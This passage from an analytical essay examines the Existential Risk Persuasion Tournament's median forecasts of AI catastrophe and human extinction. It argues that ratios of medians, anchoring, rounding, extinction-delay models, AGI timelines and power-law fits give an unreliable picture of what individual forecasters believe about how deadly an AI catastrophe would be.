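| Optimists about survival | 1%, 2.13%, 50% | 0.001%, 0.5%, 0.38% | 0.1%, 23%, 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Pessimists about survival | 0.38%, 2.13%, 50% | 0.38%, 0.1%, 50% | 100%, 5%, 100% | 100% |

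Repeating either pattern across 88 people would reproduce the published medians. The medians could therefore come from a group whose typical member thinks extinction would almost never follow a catastrophe, or from one whose typical member thinks it always would.

The medians set some limits on individual forecasts. If every forecaster's extinction forecast is at most half of their catastrophe forecast, the median extinction forecast is also at most half of the median catastrophe forecast. The same holds for any other fraction, and for minimums as well as maximums. So if the same superforecasters answered both questions, at least one must have had a personal share of 18% or more, and at least one a share of 18% or less. The ratio of the medians equals the median personal share if everyone has the same share, or if the logarithms of the two sets of forecasts follow a joint bell curve, but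 real forecasts may not meet either condition.

### Other averages

Using means instead of medians gives a different answer. Maya, Tom and Ravi's mean forecasts are 11% for catastrophe and 0.4% for extinction, so extinction makes up 3.6% of the catastrophe risk. This figure is the average of their personal shares, weighted by their catastrophe forecasts, so Ravi's share dominates because his catastrophe forecast is the highest.

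The geometric mean, which multiplies n answers together and takes the nth root, is the only one of these averages that avoids the problem. The ratio of two geometric means always equals the geometric mean of the individual ratios:

(E₁E₂…Eₙ)^(1/n) / (C₁C₂…Cₙ)^(1/n) = [(E₁/C₁)(E₂/C₂)…(Eₙ/Cₙ)]^(1/n).

The geometric mean of the three forecasters' answers is 2.1%. But a single forecast of zero makes the geometric mean zero, and one extremely small forecast can lower it a lot. The XPT includes forecasts of both kinds.

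### The spread of individual answers

*Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the forum writer titotal, shows that AI experts' forecasts of extinction by 2030 range from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. In titotal's plot of the superforecasters' answers for 2100, the highest is about 100 billion times the lowest, even excluding answers of exactly zero. The AI experts agreed more closely about 2100, with all but two of their answers between roughly 0.1% and near certainty.

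The forecasts varied widely even without the most extreme answers. A total of 163 participants, including experts on other risks, estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Seven, including six superforecasters, answered zero. Among the rest, the middle 90% of answers ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

Half of the superforecasters put the risk at 0.38% or less, and some of them thought it was thousands of times smaller than that, so the median does not describe a shared opinion. Those who answered zero may have meant only that the chance was negligible.

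Wide disagreement about extinction risk doesn't imply equally wide disagreement about how deadly a catastrophe would be. titotal points out that people often estimate AI risk by multiplying several guesses, and that independent errors in those guesses naturally produce answers many orders of magnitude apart. Suppose a forecaster multiplies the chance that someone builds a sufficiently powerful AI, the chance that it turns on people, and the chance that it then kills a tenth of them. For her extinction forecast, she multiplies the result by the chance that such a catastrophe leaves almost no survivors. When she divides her extinction forecast by her catastrophe forecast, the first three guesses cancel and only the last remains. Someone who gives 10% for catastrophe and 2% for extinction therefore has the same personal share, 20%, as someone who gives 0.01% and 0.002%, although their extinction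 forecasts differ by a factor of 1,000.

Smaller groups within the XPT suggest that the share varied. Hadshar gives separate medians for the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. The 16 superforecasters among them had medians of 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction by 2100, which implies a share of 5%, compared with 18% for all superforecasters. The five AI experts had medians of 3% and 0.24%, which implies 8%, compared with 25% for all AI experts. These are still ratios of medians, and five people is a very small group, but the differences make it harder to assume that 18% and 25% were common views throughout each group.

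### Small groups and round numbers

The median of 29 answers is the 15th when they are put in order. If the experts were a random sample, a standard calculation would place the true median between the 9th and 21st answers with at least 95% confidence. For 88 superforecasters, the range would be the 35th to the 54th answer, a much smaller share of the group.

The gap in probability between the 9th and 21st answers depends on how tightly the answers cluster near the middle. If the 27 expert answers between 0.1% and near certainty were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the 9th and 21st would be roughly 0.5% and 11%, a wide interval around a median of 3%. If most of the experts near the middle had instead answered 3%, the interval could shrink almost to nothing.

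Karger and colleagues report bootstrapped intervals for the group medians. Bootstrapping draws many random samples from the actual answers, allowing repeats, and records how much the median varies from sample to sample. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought the intervals for extinction from all causes looked narrow. Another replied that the intervals estimate what the median member of a group would say and leave out each forecaster's own uncertainty. The second reader also suspected that rounding had bunched the answers together and narrowed the intervals.

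Rounding can also make a median look more precise than it is. With an even number of answers, the median is halfway between the middle two, so the superforecasters' median of 0.225% in the post-tournament comparison could come from one person who wrote 0.2% and another who wrote 0.25%. Rounding matters even more for personal shares. If a forecaster thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% and the chance of extinction is 0.3%, but rounds the extinction figure up to 0.5%, her share rises from 15% to 25%.

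Medians can also hide inconsistent forecasts by individuals. Extinction by 2100 would also count as a catastrophe, so nobody should give extinction a higher probability than catastrophe. One participant recalled people making a similar mistake by giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. If ten superforecasters had accidentally swapped their catastrophe and extinction forecasts, the group's medians might still have looked sensible.

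### Calculating personal shares from the public data

Nobody appears to have published the XPT participants' personal catastrophe-to-extinction ratios, but the data are available in the Forecasting Research Institute's replication package. It contains every released forecast with an anonymous user ID, and it lists the superforecasters' IDs and the experts' IDs and specialities.

An analyst could use participant IDs to match each person's last forecast of catastrophe by 2100 with their last forecast of extinction by 2100. Both forecasts must be the person's own beliefs, since participants also predicted what the two groups would say. Dividing the extinction forecast by the catastrophe forecast gives the share of catastrophe risk that the person attributes to extinction. The median and spread of these shares would show how individuals' forecasts of the two risks relate, which the published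 medians don't show.

Some pairs would need special treatment:

- If someone gave zero for both events, the share is undefined. Zero for extinction alone gives a valid share of zero.
- If someone gave extinction the higher probability, the share exceeds 100%. The analyst should report how many people did this and show the results with and without them.
- If someone answered only one question, there is no pair. This applies to at least one AI expert, because 30 answered about catastrophe and 29 about extinction.
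- If someone revised one forecast in the last stage but had not touched the other since the first, the two may reflect different beliefs. The package records the stage of each forecast, so the analyst could check whether using only pairs from the same stage changes the result.

The package would not reproduce the published report exactly. FRI warns of minor discrepancies, and its code excludes a handful of valid forecasts because the tournament platform sometimes recorded the wrong times for them. It would be worth checking whether any of those exclusions affected the AI questions, since there were only 29 AI experts.

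To estimate the uncertainty in the share, the analyst should resample people rather than separate answers, so that each person's two forecasts stay together. Dividing the ends of FRI's interval for extinction by the ends of its interval for catastrophe would not give a valid interval.

### Percentages and odds

Personal shares would still depend on whether people can put very small probabilities into numbers. FRI tested this in a parallel survey of 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, FRI showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in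 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

titotal quotes both figures from FRI's report, but then gives 1 in 30 million as the new estimate for extinction from any cause. With the correct figure, that estimate fell by a factor of 750,000. The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

No plausible change of opinion about the future explains a drop this large. titotal attributes it to anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number one has recently seen or has in mind. People giving odds may think of lotteries and lightning, while people giving percentages may think of numbers between 1 and 100. At least one of the two sets of answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude, but the survey doesn't show which.

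The Forecasting Research Institute also changed the answer format and the examples at the same time. Readers commenting on its announcement suggested a way to separate the effects of the two changes. One group would answer in percentages after seeing examples of rare events, such as a 0.0003% chance of death by lightning. Another would answer in odds after seeing examples of common events, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a given number on a die.

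Both extinction estimates were far lower when people answered in odds than in percentages, but the ratio between them changed little. The estimate for AI extinction was 40% of the estimate for extinction from all causes when people answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. A ratio may therefore be informative even when a distortion makes the individual probabilities useless, but only if the distortion changes both forecasts by about the same factor. That is less likely for catastrophe and extinction because their forecast probabilities are further apart.

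An FRI employee, replying in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The reader who had raised the issue agreed but said a smaller effect could still be enormous. For example, if using odds lowered the public's estimates by six orders of magnitude, it might lower the experts' by four and the superforecasters' by three. FRI did not run the comparison on experts or superforecasters.

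### How anchors could change the ratio

FRI's background material on AI risk may also have anchored tournament participants. It listed seven earlier estimates. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, a range of 0 to 10%, and 0.05%. titotal describes how one prominent person's guess of 5% can become the moderate position in a community as others defer to it. If that had already happened among people who study AI risk, the four matching estimates would be weaker evidence than they looked.

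The list clearly did not pull everyone to 5%, because the superforecasters' median was far lower from the start. But a weaker pull could still distort the ratio. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, sees an anchor A, and reports

p^(1 − w) × A^w,

where w is the weight she gives to the anchor. If the same anchor and weight affect both of her forecasts, A cancels when she divides one by the other, and her reported share is her true share raised to the power 1 − w.

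Suppose a forecaster believes that catastrophe has a probability of 2% and extinction 0.02%, so that extinction is 1% as likely as catastrophe. With an anchor of 5% and a weight of one half, she reports 3.2% and 0.32%, which raises that ratio to 10%. With an anchor of 1 in 10 million, she reports 0.0045% and 0.00045%, and the ratio is again 10%. In this model, any anchor shared by the two forecasts brings them closer together in relative terms and makes a catastrophe seem more likely to lead to extinction than she believes.

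If the 5% anchor affects only her extinction forecast, she reports 2% for catastrophe and 0.32% for extinction, and extinction's share of her catastrophe forecast rises to 16%. Someone who believes the probabilities are 1% and 0.5% could even report a higher probability for extinction (1.6%) than for catastrophe (1%).

Reluctance to give very low or very high numbers has similar effects. titotal imagines a man who knows little about volcanoes and, to avoid seeming overconfident, gives a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. A forecaster who believes in a 5% chance of AI catastrophe and a 0.05% chance of extinction, but won't go below 1%, would report 1% for extinction, which raises extinction's share of her catastrophe forecast from 1% to 20%. One participant suspected that many people avoided going above Ord's 10% estimate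 because they treated it as the most pessimistic respectable view. Someone who believed in a 30% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of extinction, but reported 10% for catastrophe, would raise that share from 17% to 50%.

Other habits have the opposite effect. A forecaster who considers extinction absurd may write zero or 0.0001% without asking which is closer to her view, while giving serious thought to catastrophe, and this lowers extinction's share of her catastrophe forecast. The overall direction of the error is unknown without a test on the tournament's own participants.

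### The Unjournal's criticisms

In the summer of 2024, the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, released two evaluations of FRI's working paper, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and *Evaluation 2*. *Deep Analysis*, which the Unjournal produced with the AI model Claude to compare the working paper with the later journal article, lists the main complaints. The evaluators thought that the confidence intervals did not properly capture the uncertainty, that FRI had not estimated dependence or carried out statistical inference, and that its methods of combining forecasts were not appropriate. They also asked whether seeing earlier forecasts had anchored participants, and whether FRI had dealt adequately with dropouts.

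The complaint about dependence matters most for the ratio, which depends on how each person's catastrophe and extinction answers were related. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pandemics and nuclear war. But we can infer little from this correlation between topics about how likely anyone thought extinction was, given a catastrophe.

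Teammates' answers may also have depended on one another. If the 29 AI experts had worked in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.2 between answers within a group, their answers would carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. A bootstrap that treats all 29 as independent would then produce intervals that are too narrow.

The criticism of how the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) combined forecasts is harder to judge, because the best method depends on the purpose. On short-run questions with known outcomes, FRI found that the median of participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. That supports using a median to predict an event, but not to describe what a typical forecaster believes about two events together. The choice of method also greatly affects the result. Converting the 163 AI extinction forecasts for 2100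 to annual risks and leaving out the zeros gives a mean about 22 times the geometric mean.

According to *Deep Analysis*, the 2025 journal article kept the medians and bootstrapped intervals and added no measures of dependence or new statistical tests. The Unjournal acknowledged that this machine-written comparison might be wrong, or that the changes might not have been warranted, and invited the paper's authors to respond.

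## Why the gap narrows at later dates

The implied extinction share rises from 1% for 2030 to 18% for 2100 among superforecasters, and from 6% to 25% among AI experts. There are three possible reasons. Extinction may come years after the catastrophe that leads to it, so a near deadline excludes some extinctions. The AI of the next few years might be able to kill many people, while only far more powerful systems could kill nearly everyone. Estimates for the nearest date may also be the least reliable, because they are the smallest and people handle very small probabilities badly.

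### How long a delay would have to be

A simple model shows how much of the pattern delay could explain. Suppose that from 2022 onwards there is the same small chance, r, of an AI catastrophe every year. A fraction q of catastrophes end in extinction, and each of those extinctions comes d years after the catastrophe. For a deadline T years away, the chance of catastrophe is about rT. Only catastrophes in the first T − d years have time to become extinctions, so the chance of extinction is about qr(T − d). Dividing the second by the first gives

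implied extinction share = q(T − d) / T.

The yearly chance r cancels out, so the share does not depend on how worried a forecaster is about AI. If a quarter of catastrophes end in extinction after five years, the shares are:

- 2030: 25% × 3/8 = 9%
- 2050: 25% × 23/28 = 21%
- 2100: 25% × 73/78 = 23%

The experts' median forecast for extinction is 6% of their median forecast for catastrophe by 2030, 22% by 2050 and 25% by 2100. A group that always gave a catastrophe a one in four chance of ending in extinction could have produced roughly these forecasts if it expected the survivors to take a few years to die.

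The superforecasters' shares of 4% for 2050 and 18% for 2100 are harder to fit. They require q to be about 26% and the delay to be 23 or 24 years. The share for 2030 would then be zero, because no extinction could happen that soon. The actual share of 1% hardly contradicts this, since a forecast of one in a million may have been a way of writing "zero". The length of the delay is the bigger problem. A few thousand people might survive for a generation in some scenarios, but this model requires that to be typical. Mixing fast and slow extinctions doesn't help, because the average delay would still have to be at least 23 years.

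The superforecasters' medians imply a chance of catastrophe of about 0.001% a year until 2030, 0.036% a year from then until 2050, and 0.028% a year after that. If the model uses these rates instead of a constant one, catastrophes before 2050 come later on average, and a delay of about 17 years is enough to fit the superforecasters' forecasts. That is still more than three times the delay that fits the experts' forecasts.

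If superforecasters had such a long delay in mind, they agreed with the experts that about a quarter of catastrophes would eventually lead to extinction, and disagreed only about how quickly extinction would follow.

### The risk added in each period

A forecast for 2100 includes the risk before 2050, so subtracting the 2050 forecast from it shows how much risk each group added for the years in between. The table gives these differences for the medians that Hadshar reports.

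| Group | Period | Added catastrophe risk (points) | Added extinction risk (points) | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022–2030 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1% |
| Superforecasters | 2030–2050 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 4% |
| Superforecasters | 2050–2100 | 1.40 | 0.35 | 25% |
| AI experts | 2022–2030 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 6% |
| AI experts | 2030–2050 | 4.65 | 1.08 | 23% |
| AI experts | 2050–2100 | 7 | 1.9 | 27% |

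Superforecasters thought catastrophe in the second half of the century was much less likely than experts did, but the two groups were close on how much extinction risk they added for those years relative to catastrophe risk. This share was a quarter for superforecasters and only slightly higher for experts. The groups differed mainly before 2050, especially between 2030 and 2050, when the experts' share was more than five times the superforecasters'.

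A five-year delay would give 9% for the first period and 25% for each of the other two, because after 2030 the extinctions delayed into a period roughly offset those delayed out of it. These figures are close to the experts' 6%, 23% and 27%. But the superforecasters' figure for 2030 to 2050 was only 4%, so something else must explain why they expected so few extinctions in those years.

These shares are only rough estimates, because subtracting group medians has the same weakness as dividing them. If three people put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 0%, 1% and 2%, and the chance by 2100 at 3%, 1% and 2%, in the same order, the median rises from 1% to 2%, even though the first person added three points and the other two added nothing.

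A rough check is to look only at the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers. Among the 16 superforecasters in this group, the share also jumps late, from 0.4% for 2030–2050 to 6% for 2050–2100. Among the five AI experts, it falls from 17% to 6%. With five people that fall could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to treat the experts' steady share of about a quarter as settled.

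### Waiting for more capable AI

Some teams linked extinction directly to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. In the documents that Hadshar quotes, one team's argument for a low extinction forecast was that extinction would probably require AGI, and that current methods might never produce it. On the catastrophe question, another team pointed out that narrower systems could be dangerous in areas that already carry catastrophic risks, such as war, nuclear material and pathogens.

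Vermeer, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, made a similar distinction in a 2025 article for Scientific American. A nuclear war started by AI would probably leave enough survivors to rebuild the species. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Killing close to 100% would probably take a combination of pathogens designed to do so, with AI spreading them quickly around the world. An AI system could start a nuclear war just by misreading a radar signal, but such a system could not carry out the pathogen attack.

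The tournament's forecasts of when AGI would arrive offer a test of this idea. In a separate post on AI timelines, Hadshar reports participants' estimates of the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030, 2050 and 2100 that AGI exists. The superforecasters' medians were 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%, and the AI experts' were 9%, 46% and 87%.

If only AGI can cause extinction, the risk should depend on how many years people live alongside it. Drawing straight lines between the superforecasters' answers, starting from zero in 2022, gives an average of 2.2 years with AGI before 2050 and 26 years before 2100, a twelvefold increase. Their extinction forecast rises by a similar factor, and is 13 times as high for 2100 as for 2050. Their catastrophe forecast is only 2.9 times as high, which is close to the increase in calendar time since 2022, from 28 years to 78.

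The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because only about 30 superforecasters answered the AGI question, compared with 88 for the risk questions, and the calculation fails for 2030. If catastrophe risk had accumulated at a steady rate from the start, the forecast for 2030 would have been about 0.2%, 20 times what the superforecasters gave. They must have thought that catastrophe also required some progress in AI, though less than extinction did.

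The experts' forecasts do not fit the same rule. Their answers imply 5.9 years with AGI before 2050 and 39 before 2100, an increase by a factor of 6.7, but their extinction forecast rises by a factor of only 2.7. They may have expected most of the danger to come soon after AGI arrived. However, only five AI experts answered the AGI question.

The experts' earlier dates for AGI can explain only part of the gap between their extinction forecasts and the superforecasters'. The experts' forecasts imply 2.7 times as many years with AGI before 2050, but their extinction forecast for that date is 37 times as high.

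Superforecasters have since come to expect AGI sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster gives an 80% chance that most members of an expert panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, their middle estimate for the date is 2047. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047, roughly double what superforecasters gave for 2050 in the tournament. The panel's experts also give 80%, with a middle estimate of 2050, which is close to the view of the five experts in 2022. The two surveys define AGI differently and had different participants, but if expectations about AI capability explain the superforecasters' low extinction share for 2050, they should give a higher one today.

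Nobody has published the forecasts needed to check whether more capable AI would raise extinction's share of the catastrophe risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's forecasts of an AI catastrophe, as the tournament defined it, but none for extinction. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The median forecasts for 2050 and 2100 are therefore about five times as high with rapid progress. More capable AI would raise extinction's share only if it increased the risk of extinction by an even larger factor.

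### Small numbers and other dangers

Crude reporting of tiny probabilities mainly affects the forecasts for 2030. The 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave the same median for AI extinction by 2030 as superforecasters overall, 0.0001%, but their median for catastrophe was 0.001% instead of 0.01%. That difference raises the ratio of extinction to catastrophe from 1% to 10%. In this group the ratio then drops to 0.4% for 2050 and rises to 5% for 2100, so it doesn't fall steadily.

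Rounding is a much weaker explanation for the superforecasters' low share for 2050. Their median extinction forecast for that date was 0.03%, and it would have had to be 0.16% to bring their share up to the experts' 22%. Superforecasters can presumably tell the difference between 3 in 10,000 and 16 in 10,000.

The superforecasters' answers about other dangers show whether near dates always produce low extinction shares. These shares come from the medians in Hadshar's post.

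| Danger | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Non-human causes | 15% | 9% | 9% |

For non-human causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, the share is highest for 2030, even though the extinction forecast behind it was only 0.0004%, so very small probabilities do not automatically make extinction look unlikely relative to catastrophe. Asteroids do not become more capable over time, so the lack of any rise in the share fits the capability explanation. But superforecasters could look up how often large asteroids strike the Earth, which probably kept their catastrophe and extinction forecasts in proportion.

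The nuclear figures are harder to explain, because nuclear weapons already exist. The extinction share still rises ninefold between 2030 and 2100. If extinction came five years after a war, perhaps because famine takes time to spread, the share would rise by a factor of only two and a half. The superforecasters may have expected larger arsenals or deadlier weapons later in the century. If not, the rise suggests that they considered extinction in the near future almost unthinkable whatever the cause, which may also explain some of the rise for AI.

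### Forecasts that assume AGI arrives by 2070

After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070 and to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. It asked the same questions about "transformative AI", defined as AI that coincides with a year in which the world economy grows to more than 115% of its previous peak. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023. Participants did not discuss the questions in teams and were not rewarded for accuracy. Hadshar reports these medians for the 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts who answered. The last column shows how much of the risk by 2200 falls after 2100.

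| Assumption | Group | By 2100 | By 2200 | Part after 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 | Superforecasters | 1% | 3% | 67% |
| AGI by 2070 | AI experts | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | Superforecasters | 1% | 3% | 67% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | AI experts | 3% | 5% | 40% |

Assuming AGI arrives by 2070, two thirds of the superforecasters' median extinction risk through 2200 falls after 2100, so a 2100 deadline leaves out most of it. For the experts, only a seventh falls after 2100, so extending the deadline to 2200 changes their forecast little. When the forecasts assume transformative AI instead, the experts' risk is less concentrated before 2100 and the two groups differ less.

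The superforecasters' numbers can arise without a long delay between catastrophe and extinction, although they appear to support one. Suppose AGI arrives in 2050, which is about the average date implied by their tournament answers if it arrives before 2070. If the yearly risk of extinction is constant from then on, a 1% chance over the 50 years to 2100 becomes 3% over the 150 years to 2200, which matches their forecast. If extinctions instead come 23.5 years after each catastrophe, as the earlier model required, the chance by 2200 should be almost 5%. This is slight evidence against the long delay. The test is weak because the result depends on when AGI arrives. If it arrives in 2030, the version with the delay gives 3.2%, which is closer to the forecast than the 2.4% from the version without it.

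If the experts had assumed a constant yearly risk, their forecast would have risen from 6% to about 17%. It rose only to 7%, which suggests they expected humanity to be fairly safe from extinction if it survived the first decades of AGI.

Without a matching question about catastrophe, there is no way to tell how many of the later extinctions would follow a catastrophe from before 2100. If superforecasters had given a 6% chance of catastrophe by 2100, assuming AGI, and every later extinction followed one of those catastrophes, half of the catastrophes before 2100 would eventually end in extinction. If every later extinction instead followed a catastrophe in the twenty-second century, only a sixth of those before 2100 would.

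The survey's wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. Hadshar's table labels them as forecasts of extinction from AI, but the question she quotes is about the probability of "human extinction" and does not specify AI as the cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, the same as their answer here. Respondents who took the question literally could have included nuclear war and pandemics, in which case the assumption of AGI might have added little or nothing to their forecasts. If respondents considered only AI, the assumption more than quadrupled the superforecasters' median, from 0.225% to 1%, and tripled the experts', from 2%.

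## What the gap implies about the spread of possible death tolls

A severity distribution gives the probability of each possible death toll from an AI disaster, from a handful of people to everyone. The XPT's two questions provide only two points on it, the chance that more than 800 million people die and the chance that almost all 8 billion do. The superforecasters' medians for 2100 imply a catastrophe in 213 of 10,000 possible futures. In 175 of those 213, humanity does not go extinct, and the toll could be anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all but 5,000 people.

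This table shows three ways to fill the range. All the numbers are futures out of 10,000, and every column adds up to 213.

| Part of humanity killed | Thinning tail | Two peaks | Peak just above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 25% | 106 | 80 | 170 |
| 25% to 50% | 43 | 5 | 3 |
| 50% to 90% | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| Over 90%, but at least 5,000 survive | 3 | 85 | 1 |
| Extinction | 38 | 38 | 38 |

In the thinning tail, larger death tolls are always less likely than smaller ones, as might be the case if AI disasters came in all sizes. The two-peaked version fits the view that people will either stop a dangerous AI early or lose almost completely. In the last column, nearly all catastrophes short of extinction have death tolls close to the minimum that counts as a catastrophe.

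If the typical tolls in the four bands with survivors are 15%, 35%, 70% and 97% of humanity, the average catastrophe with survivors kills 2.3 billion people in the first distribution, 4.6 billion in the second and 1.3 billion in the third. The chance that AI kills more than half of humanity is 0.64%, 1.28% and 0.40%, respectively.

The catastrophe and extinction forecasts together set limits on the expected number of deaths, which is the sum of each possible toll multiplied by its probability. The superforecasters' medians imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI catastrophes by 2100 if every catastrophe with survivors kills exactly 10% of humanity, and 170 million if every one kills nearly everybody. The AI experts' medians imply between 312 million and 960 million. These ranges don't overlap, so the experts' medians imply more expected deaths however each group thought the death tolls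 were spread. But extinction could account for 18% to 68% of the superforecasters' total.

### Fitting a power law

The usual way to draw a line between two such points is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a death toll x is

P(deaths > x) = k × x^(−α).

The constant k sets the overall level of risk, and α sets how quickly the chance falls as the toll rises. Extinction kills about ten times as many people as the smallest catastrophe, so dividing the catastrophe forecast by the extinction forecast removes k and leaves

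P(C) / P(E) = (8 billion / 800 million)^α = 10^α.

The superforecasters' ratio of 5.6 gives an α of about 0.75, and the experts' ratio of 4 gives 0.6. Doubling the death toll therefore cuts the probability by 40% for superforecasters and 34% for experts. Since α is calculated from the catastrophe-to-extinction ratio and an assumed distribution shape, it adds no new information about what anyone believed.

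Under that assumption, an α below 1 means the largest disasters account for most of the expected deaths. With the superforecasters' exponent, disasters that kill 40–80% of humanity are less common than those that kill 10–20%, but they account for more of the expected deaths. Without an upper limit on the toll, the expected number of deaths would be infinite.

History gives some reason to try a power law. In the mid-twentieth century, the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson compiled lists of wars and found that the number of wars falls roughly as a power of the death toll. But very few recorded wars killed even 1% of humanity, so they offer little guidance on how the pattern continues for death tolls from 10% to 100%.

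The record for disease is longer but disputed. According to Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, forecasters disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust old statistics. Teams most often put the historical rate of pathogens killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35% a year, and several noted that this would mean a 20% to 24% chance by 2100. The median forecast for natural pathogens was 3.63% among superforecasters and 8.14% among biorisk experts. Forecasters mostly cited modern medicine as the reason for forecasting below the historical rate, so even a well-measured historical curve would not have settled their forecasts.

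### Testing the line at other points

Extending the AI line to smaller disasters soon gives absurd probabilities. At 8 million deaths, a hundredth of the catastrophe threshold, the superforecasters' line gives a 67% chance that AI will cause a disaster at least that large by 2100, and the experts' line gives 192%. Nothing in the XPT suggests that the experts expected about two such disasters this century, which is another way to read 192%. The line must therefore flatten somewhere below the catastrophe threshold.

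FRI asked about a third death toll for pathogens, but not for AI. In the main tournament, participants estimated the chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years. The threshold for catastrophe is ten times as high, and extinction would kill about ten times as many people again, so a power law would give the same exponent for both steps. The table uses the medians that Williams reports.

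| Pathogens and group | Over 1% die | Over 10% die | Extinction | α, 1% to 10% | α, 10% to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered, superforecasters | 4% | 0.8% | 0.01% | 0.70 | 1.90 |
| Engineered, biorisk experts | 10.25% | 3% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Natural, superforecasters | 3.63% | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.56 | 2.74 |
| Natural, biorisk experts | 8.14% | 0.85% | 0.01% | 0.98 | 1.93 |

Only the biorisk experts' forecasts for engineered pathogens lie close to a straight line. In the other three rows, the chance falls much faster between the second answer and extinction than between the first two answers. Extending the line through the superforecasters' first two answers about natural pathogens would put the chance of extinction at about 0.28%, roughly 150 times their actual forecast. For engineered pathogens, the same method would give 16 times their actual forecast.

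The comparison is flawed because the answers come from different exercises. FRI kept the questions about pathogen catastrophes and extinction out of the main tournament because written arguments about them might have given dangerous people ideas. It asked these questions in one-off surveys before and after the tournament, without discussion or written reasons. The figures here come from the later survey, which only seven biorisk experts completed. The difference in method could explain some of the contrast, but hardly a factor of 150.

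The relationship between death toll and probability changes even more sharply in forecasts about nuclear weapons. In its post on nuclear risk, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event by 2030. They gave a 0.5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by then and a 0.001% chance of extinction. The probability falls by a factor of only eight between the first two events, although the death toll grows 800,000-fold. It then falls by a factor of 500 between catastrophe and extinction, while the toll grows tenfold.

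This makes sense if a nuclear exchange is likely to escalate once it starts but unlikely to kill everyone, a pattern that a single exponent cannot describe. The same could be true of AI, with different mechanisms causing small and large disasters.

### Counting survivors instead of deaths

Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, but a power law has no upper limit. Taken literally, the superforecasters' line gives a 0.38% chance of more than 8 billion deaths, which is impossible. The figure makes sense only if we assume that any disaster powerful enough to kill more than 8 billion people would kill everyone.

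A scale of deaths also makes the worst outcomes look almost the same size. Killing 90% of humanity means 7.2 billion deaths and killing 99.99% means just under 8 billion, although 800 million people survive the first disaster and only 800,000 survive the second.

The smallest catastrophe would leave 1.4 million times as many survivors as the extinction threshold. Suppose that the chance of having at most s survivors is proportional to s^β. To match the superforecasters' two medians, β must be about 0.12, so each tenfold cut in the number of survivors lowers the probability by about a quarter. A different curve could match both medians and still give different probabilities for almost every death toll between the two thresholds.

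| People still alive | Power law in deaths | Power law in survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Under 7.2 billion | 2.13% | 2.13% |
| Under 4 billion | 0.64% | 1.98% |
| Under 800 million | 0.41% | 1.63% |
| Under 80 million | 0.38% | 1.23% |
| Under 800,000 | 0.38% | 0.70% |
| Under 5,000 | 0.38% | 0.38% |

The share of catastrophes that leave fewer than 800 million survivors without ending in extinction is 1.5% with the curve for deaths and 59% with the curve for survivors. Anyone planning to help a small group of survivors would consider this share the most important number in the forecast, but the XPT's medians cannot determine it.

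Neither curve is obviously right. Counting deaths suits disasters that differ mainly in how much damage they do at the start, while counting survivors suits a process that has to overcome a series of obstacles, each protecting a tenth of the people who are left. FRI could have distinguished the two by also asking for the chance that AI leaves fewer than 800 million people alive. The curves give probabilities for this that differ by a factor of four, which is large enough to show up in a median of 88 forecasts.

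### How AI compares with other dangers

The superforecasters' catastrophe-to-extinction ratio for 2100 was much lower for AI than for anything else FRI asked about. The experts in each row of this table specialise in that row's danger, except in the row for non-human causes.

| Danger | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio | Experts: catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
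| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 5.6 | 12% | 3% | 4 |
| Non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 12 | 0.09% | – | – |
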